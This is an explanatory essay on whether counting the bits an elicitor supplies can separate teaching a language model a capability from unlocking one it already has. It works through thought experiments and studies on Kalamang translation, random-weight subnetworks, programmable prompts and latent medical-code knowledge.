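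Choosing one of 1,000 examples supplies up to 10 bits, so counting bits makes the trick less effective. Excess description length would not include those bits. The numbered list of rules is part of the learner before the count begins, which the crediting rule allows.

In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed a condition that excludes such codes. As *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains, it requires a learner who has settled on a rule to keep it after seeing more examples that fit it. The numbering code can violate this condition, because adding the second example to the fifth could make the learner switch from the fifth rule to the second, even if both examples fit the fifth rule. The condition is clearest when the learner gets all its examples at once. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2019) says that collusion is less well understood when examples arrive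 one after another, as they do in fine-tuning.

In subliminal learning, shared weights can serve the purpose of a code without anyone agreeing on one. Another remedy from teaching theory fits this problem better. According to *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017), Angluin and Kriķis proposed giving the teacher and student incompatible sets of possible rules, so that they can't rely on a shared list. An examiner can do something similar by giving the same help to a model from another family. If the help fails there, the examiner should train that model directly on the task, as Dubiński and colleagues did with Nemotron. If direct training works, the second model was able to learn the task, so the help probably depended on something particular to the first model's weights.

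## Whether the count separates teaching from unlocking

If an elicitor supplied only a few bits, that is supposed to show that the model already had the capability. The argument has five steps:

1. Reaching a certain score on a task requires a certain amount of information.
2. All of that information came from the model or the elicitor.
3. The elicitor supplied only a few bits.
4. So most of the information was already in the model.
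5. So the model already had the capability.

The largest Olmo3 model scored 72.2% on school word problems with the help of a 4,358-bit program. The program's size limits how much information the elicitor could have contributed, and this limit is the firmest part of the argument. How much information word problems require is a matter of judgement. The claim that everything came from either the model or the elicitor also has exceptions. A message encrypted with a one-time pad is in neither source alone, and a model that can search the web during the test has a third source.

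An examiner can largely avoid these problems by choosing a clearly complicated task and turning off the model's tools. The last two steps need more scrutiny.

### A safe with a 20-bit combination

Suppose a safe has 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million. An examiner tells the model the right one, and the model types it in and opens the safe. The examiner has supplied 20 bits, far fewer than the word problems took. Anyone who treats a small count as proof of unlocking would have to conclude that the model could open the safe all along, although it knew nothing about the combination.

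The model's share avoids this mistake. A program that opens the safe needs 20 bits with or without the model, apart from a short instruction to type the number, so the model's share is 1 − 20/20 = 0.

The answer changes if the task includes more than the number. Suppose the model has to turn a dial with a robot arm, and a standalone program to control the arm would take 100,000 bits. Opening the safe without the model now takes 100,020 bits, and the examiner still supplies only 20, so the model's share is 99.98%. That share fairly describes where the bits came from, but without the examiner's 20 bits, the model would open the safe about once in a million tries. Because a high share doesn't mean that the model would do well without help, the unaided score should be reported with it.

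Adding more safes separates the two kinds of information. The skill with the dial works on every safe, but each safe needs its own 20-bit combination. For a million safes, the combinations take 20 million bits and the model's share falls to about 0.5%. The 4,358-bit program for word problems, by contrast, works unchanged on every new problem.

### Help that is longer than necessary

A large count can also be misleading. Suppose the examiner had helped the model that wrote "1,692" by showing it a hundred solved problems, each with a page of working and an answer in bare digits. These would contain hundreds of thousands of bits of text, but the model would have used almost none of it, since the instruction "Answer in digits only" was enough.

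The examiner can check for this by removing parts of the help until the score drops, although a different short version of the help might still have worked.

An inefficient technique can also make unlocking look like teaching. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Chen, Perin and others, who defined a model's superficial knowledge as whatever it can do after training changes only its final layer. By that test, school word problems required more than superficial knowledge. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the technique on Olmo3-7B, the programs were long and the scores were low, and other methods did better with fewer bits. The poor results are therefore better evidence of the limits of training only the final layer than of what the model lacked.

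### A newly invented card game

Many tasks require both facts that the elicitor has to supply and skill that the model may already have. Suppose an examiner invents a card game in which the second-highest card wins each trick and hearts count against whoever takes them. The model reads the rules and then beats experienced card players more often than not. The rules had to come from the examiner, because the game was new. But the model supplied the skill to judge when to hold back a high card and to guess what an opponent has left, which the rules didn't cover.

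In an invented example, the rules of the card game take 1,000 bits. A standalone program that plays any legal card takes 1,500 bits, and one that plays well takes 10,000, assuming a time limit that rules out searching every possible sequence of cards. Given only the rules, the model can do both, so it supplies the remaining 500 bits (33%) for legal play and 9,000 bits (90%) for good play.

This game was new, so it would be odd to say that the model could already play it. The model could already play games of this kind once somebody explained the rules. The high share supports that claim, and the examiner can check it by changing the rules. If the lowest card now wins and the model adjusts its play, it is using the rules it was given and not just replaying a familiar game.

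### Translating Kalamang from a book

Kalamang, a Papuan language, provides a real example of the same mixture. Linguists documented it only recently, and language models have seen little or none of it in training. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues put a Kalamang grammar book in the prompt and reported that models could then translate between Kalamang and English. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book enabled the translation.

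They separated the book's translated sentences and words from its explanations of grammar and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. The test had 100 sentences. The scores below are in chrF++, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's letters and words match those of a reference translation.

| What the prompt contained | Length (tokens) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
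|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| A separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they worked as well as the whole book for translation into English and nearly as well for translation into Kalamang. When the researchers arranged the example sentences more neatly and added word-by-word glosses, the score for translation into Kalamang rose to 33.7. They conclude that almost all the improvement came from the examples.

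That is true of what the explanations add to the examples, but on their own the explanations produced half of the whole book's gain in translation into Kalamang and two-thirds of its gain in translation into English. The two parts evidently overlap, so how much credit the explanations get depends on whether we count them before or after the examples.

The overlap may be mostly vocabulary, since explanations of grammar mention many words in passing. Aycock and colleagues found that scores closely followed the proportion of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. The word list also supports this explanation, because it is about one-eleventh as long as the book but produced more than two-thirds of the book's gain in both directions. Counting every bit of the book would therefore greatly overstate how much information the model needed.

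Some of the score doesn't require a language model. Replacing each word with its dictionary translation scored 18.9 into Kalamang and 18.2 into English, more than Gemini scored without help. A model deserves little credit for reaching that level. With the word list, Gemini scored about ten points higher than this word-by-word method, presumably because it could choose between meanings and put the words in a sensible order.

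The same kind of help brought no real gain in languages that Gemini already knew. It scored 42.5 translating from English into Nepali without help and 42.6 with a Nepali grammar in the prompt. A grammar of Guarani, which it knew less well, lowered its score from 26.6 to 22.2. The length of the help is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular model learns from it.

### Having information and using it

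A later experiment kept the Kalamang material the same and changed the model's skill at using it. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to translate other languages with the help of dictionary entries, translated sentences and passages of grammar. They kept Kalamang out of the training, then tested the model on it with the same kinds of material. Its score into Kalamang was 34.6, compared with 25.6 before training. (These scores are in chrF, which ignores whole words, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.)

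Without the material, training raised the score only from 14.7 to 16.9. So the model had learned very little Kalamang, but it had become much better at using a dictionary and examples. The reference translation of one Kalamang sentence was "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." With the material, the trained model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold." A version trained and tested without the material wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound."

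The grammar passages again contributed least. In separate training runs, leaving out the dictionary entries lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by 8.4 points, leaving out the translated sentences lowered it by 7.3, and leaving out the grammar lowered it by only 1.5. But each prompt included just two grammar passages, and a program had picked them because their text resembled the sentence to be translated, so they may often have been the wrong passages.

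Other research suggests that models struggle partly because of the form of the explanations. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites an experiment in which models had trouble finding the right rule and applying complicated ones. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which translation improved when people rewrote grammatical rules in a structured form. The explanations therefore seem to contain useful information that models have difficulty extracting from ordinary prose.

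As with the card game, the elicitor supplied the facts about Kalamang, and the model supplied English and some general skill at translation. Success with the book shows that the model could translate an unfamiliar language, not very well, with a word list and some examples, rather than that it already knew Kalamang.

### Subnetworks of random networks

The crediting rule was supposed to answer the trivialization objection, that almost every large network has almost every capability if any amount of adjustment is allowed. Networks with random weights are the hardest test of that answer. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) took an image-recognition network with 69 million random weights, chose which weights to keep unchanged, and set the rest to zero.

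To make the choice, the researchers scored every weight and kept the top 30% in each layer. Training adjusted the scores, so a discarded weight could return if including it would have reduced the error. The resulting subnetwork recognised 73.3% of test images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. That equals the accuracy of ResNet-34, a conventionally trained network of about the same size.

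The choice of which weights to keep contains a great deal of information, which is a reason to doubt that the random network could recognise images all along. Picking 30% of 69 million weights takes up to about 0.88 bits per weight, or 61 million bits. Keeping half of them would have raised the limit to one bit per weight.

Ramanujan and colleagues give a simple argument for why good subnetworks exist. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork is good enough, and let S be the number of subnetworks. If we treat the subnetworks as independent, the probability that none is good enough is (1 − q)ˢ, which approaches zero as the network gets wider and S grows. For example, suppose one subnetwork in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is good enough. A network with two million weights has 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ subnetworks, so it almost certainly contains many good ones. But specifying one still takes about −log₂ q bits, which is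 a million in this example, however wide the network is.

The random weights barely reduce the information the elicitor has to supply. A standalone program could generate the same weights from a short starting number. If the generator took 5,000 bits, already having the weights could shorten the program by at most about 5,000 bits. There may be a much shorter program than the 61-million-bit one, but even if the task needed only a million bits, the random weights would account for at most 0.5% of them. If the weights had come from real coin tosses, no short program could reproduce them exactly, but a standalone program could use generated weights instead and should do just as well.

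The method also works for language. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, made every layer of a translation model from the same random weights by choosing a different subset for each layer. The model reached 29.45 BLEU on one standard translation test and 17.29 on another. When they added a pretrained embedding layer, which converts words into lists of numbers, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of those of a fully trained model. Some of the credit for these higher scores belongs to the embedding layer's earlier training, and nearly all the rest belongs to whoever chose the subsets.

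The count therefore answers the objection well for random networks, because a short program can generate their weights, which limits how much the weights could contribute to any task. Trained weights have no such short description, so an examiner can't dismiss their contribution in the same way.

### Prompts that work as programs

A prompt can be as powerful as a choice of weights. Qiu, Xu and colleagues proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) that a single Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can compute anything a computer can if given the right prompt. They designed this Transformer by hand for the proof.

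The prompt is a program in a very simple language. Its instructions move left or right along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the digit on the tape, or stop. The Transformer carries them out and writes down each step so that it can work out what the tapes contain. The same prompt works for every input of any length. There are infinitely many such inputs, so a finite prompt can't simply list the answers.

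The crediting rule gives this one Transformer little credit for playing chess, translating Finnish or proving theorems, which is more sensible than saying, on a generous definition, that it can do all three. The Transformer runs programs, and the elicitor has to write them. If a short program can describe the Transformer, the prompt can't be much shorter than the best standalone program for the task. For example, if the description takes 20,000 bits and the task requires 2,000,000, the Transformer's share is at most about 1%. The share could be higher for a very simple task, because a ready-made machine for running programs is then a larger part of what the task requires.

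The result may extend beyond hand-built Transformers to ordinary language models. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, prove that a language model can carry out any algorithm if its outputs are chained together, and show that this is possible even with random weights. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because people can find suitable prompts in ordinary language, but doesn't expand what the model can compute.

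They call these abilities "intrinsic capabilities". Under the crediting rule, the term would apply to fewer abilities. Suppose a random model needs a prompt of two million bits to translate, while a trained model needs only "Translate this into French". The random model's elicitor has supplied practically all of the information, whereas training has put that information into the trained model's weights. A prompt's length doesn't determine how easy it is to find, though, since a short prompt may be a strange string of symbols that nobody would think of and a long one may be simple to write.

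### An answer file in the weights

Even if most of the information was in the model, the model may not have been able to do the task. Suppose a developer hides a 2,000,000-bit translation program in a model's weight file, in a place the network never reads. When anyone runs the model, it can't translate a word.

Conditional task complexity treats the weights as an ordinary file that a program can read in any way. A program of perhaps 1,000 bits could find the hidden translator and run it. Since the standalone translator takes 2,000,000 bits, the model's share is 99.95%. That figure is correct for the file, but it doesn't measure what the network can do.

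The remedy is to restrict how the adapting program may use the weights. It could be allowed only to run the network, fine-tune it or attach an adapter, which is how Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs worked. Under this restriction, the hidden translator is useless, so the model gets no credit for it.

A less artificial version is harder to exclude. Suppose the developer trains the network to recite the translation program when somebody types "recite". The network still can't translate, just as a person who has memorised a recipe in a language they don't understand can't cook the dish. But a user can ask for the program and run it on a computer. The user needs very little extra information, so the crediting rule rightly gives the network most of the credit for the result. Saying that the model can translate would still be misleading, because a separate computer does the translating. An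 examiner should therefore report which tools the program used as well as its length.

The small Qwen model's progress with Kalamang is a milder case. The model already had the dictionary entries and example sentences in its prompt before training, but it used them much less effectively then. Information in the weights may be equally hard for a model to use.

### A fast learner

A few bits may also be enough because the model learns quickly. Suppose the examiner invents an operation, ★, which means "multiply the two numbers and write the digits of the result backwards", so that 47 ★ 36 = 2961. A model that can multiply and reverse a string of digits will get it right at once from this one-sentence explanation, even though it did not know the operation before.

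Donoway and colleagues explain why one example can unlock a capability by supposing that the model is choosing among things it can already do. The invented operation shows that a model can also combine existing abilities into something new. In both cases, the elicitor supplies few bits and the model supplies the rest. The count can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only the information the model lacked.

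The difference between teaching a capability and unlocking it matters for predicting what else the model could do. If the model had the capability all along, its success is little evidence about other tasks. If it learns quickly, it may need equally little help with many tasks that nobody has tested. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know how much help a user would need.

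To tell teaching from unlocking, an examiner can invent tasks that are about as complicated as the real one but could not have appeared in training. For multiplication, this could be a made-up operation on numbers with a similarly long method. If the model learns the made-up operation from as little help as ordinary multiplication, fast learning is enough to explain how it learned to multiply. If the made-up operation takes a hundred times as much help, the model probably already knew most of ordinary multiplication. The comparison requires tasks of similar difficulty, which are easier to find for isolated facts than for skills.

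### Facts that a model half knows

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) made this kind of comparison using facts in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the codes for 800 terms in a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms. For example, the code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. They recorded how many passes through the data the model needed to get each code right.

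Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times, sampling each word according to its probability. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right. It learned these codes in 2.9 passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the others. Of the codes it had latent knowledge of, the model took 1.0 pass to learn those it had got right in at least 10% of its attempts, and 3.4 to learn the rest.

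Terms that appear more often in medical databases were also easier to learn, so familiarity with the subject could explain some of the difference. After allowing for that, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that a code the model had latent knowledge of was still about 2.7 times as likely to be learned at a given point, averaged over training.

We can express these traces in bits to show how much of a code the model already has. The catalogue has 18,961 entries, so picking the right code takes about 14.2 bits if all are equally likely. If a model gives the right code in one attempt out of 50, supplying the code takes about 5.6 bits, and the model already has roughly 60% of the information. If it is right in one attempt out of ten, supplying the code takes 3.3 bits, and the model already has about 77%.

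Whether a code is classed as latent knowledge also depends on the number of attempts, as it did for the chains of operations that models failed 128 times. A code that the model gives 3% of the time has a 22% chance of never appearing in 50 attempts.

By the end of training, the model had also learned 69.7% of the codes without a detected trace, compared with 98.4% of those with one. The paper's discussion gives these figures as 60% and 100%, but the ones used here fit its overall result of 71.9% better. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model many codes for which there was no sign of earlier knowledge, though these took longer to learn.

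A second experiment kept the test answers out of the training data, as Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning did. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 codes from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. The model gave the right code for 22 of the 379 at some point during training. Nearly all of these were among the 40 or so codes of which the model had latent knowledge.

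This supports the idea that training brought out what the model half knew. But the measure is generous, because a code counted as a success if the model got it right after any one of the 20 passes, even if it later got it wrong again. Of 43 codes the model knew before training, it later got 24 wrong at least once, and this was much more likely for codes outside the training set.

Grading only the model's top answer can also make a gradual change look sudden. If training raises the probability of the right code from 30% to 32% while a wrong code stays at 31%, the top answer changes from wrong to right, though the right code's surprisal has fallen by only about 0.09 bits.

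For a single fact, teaching and unlocking are the ends of a continuous scale. Skills with many parts could behave differently. Excess description length curves have different shapes for teaching and unlocking, and training a model on a prerequisite skill can change one shape into the other. Teaching the prerequisite in small stages and measuring the curve after each stage would show whether the shape changes gradually or all at once.
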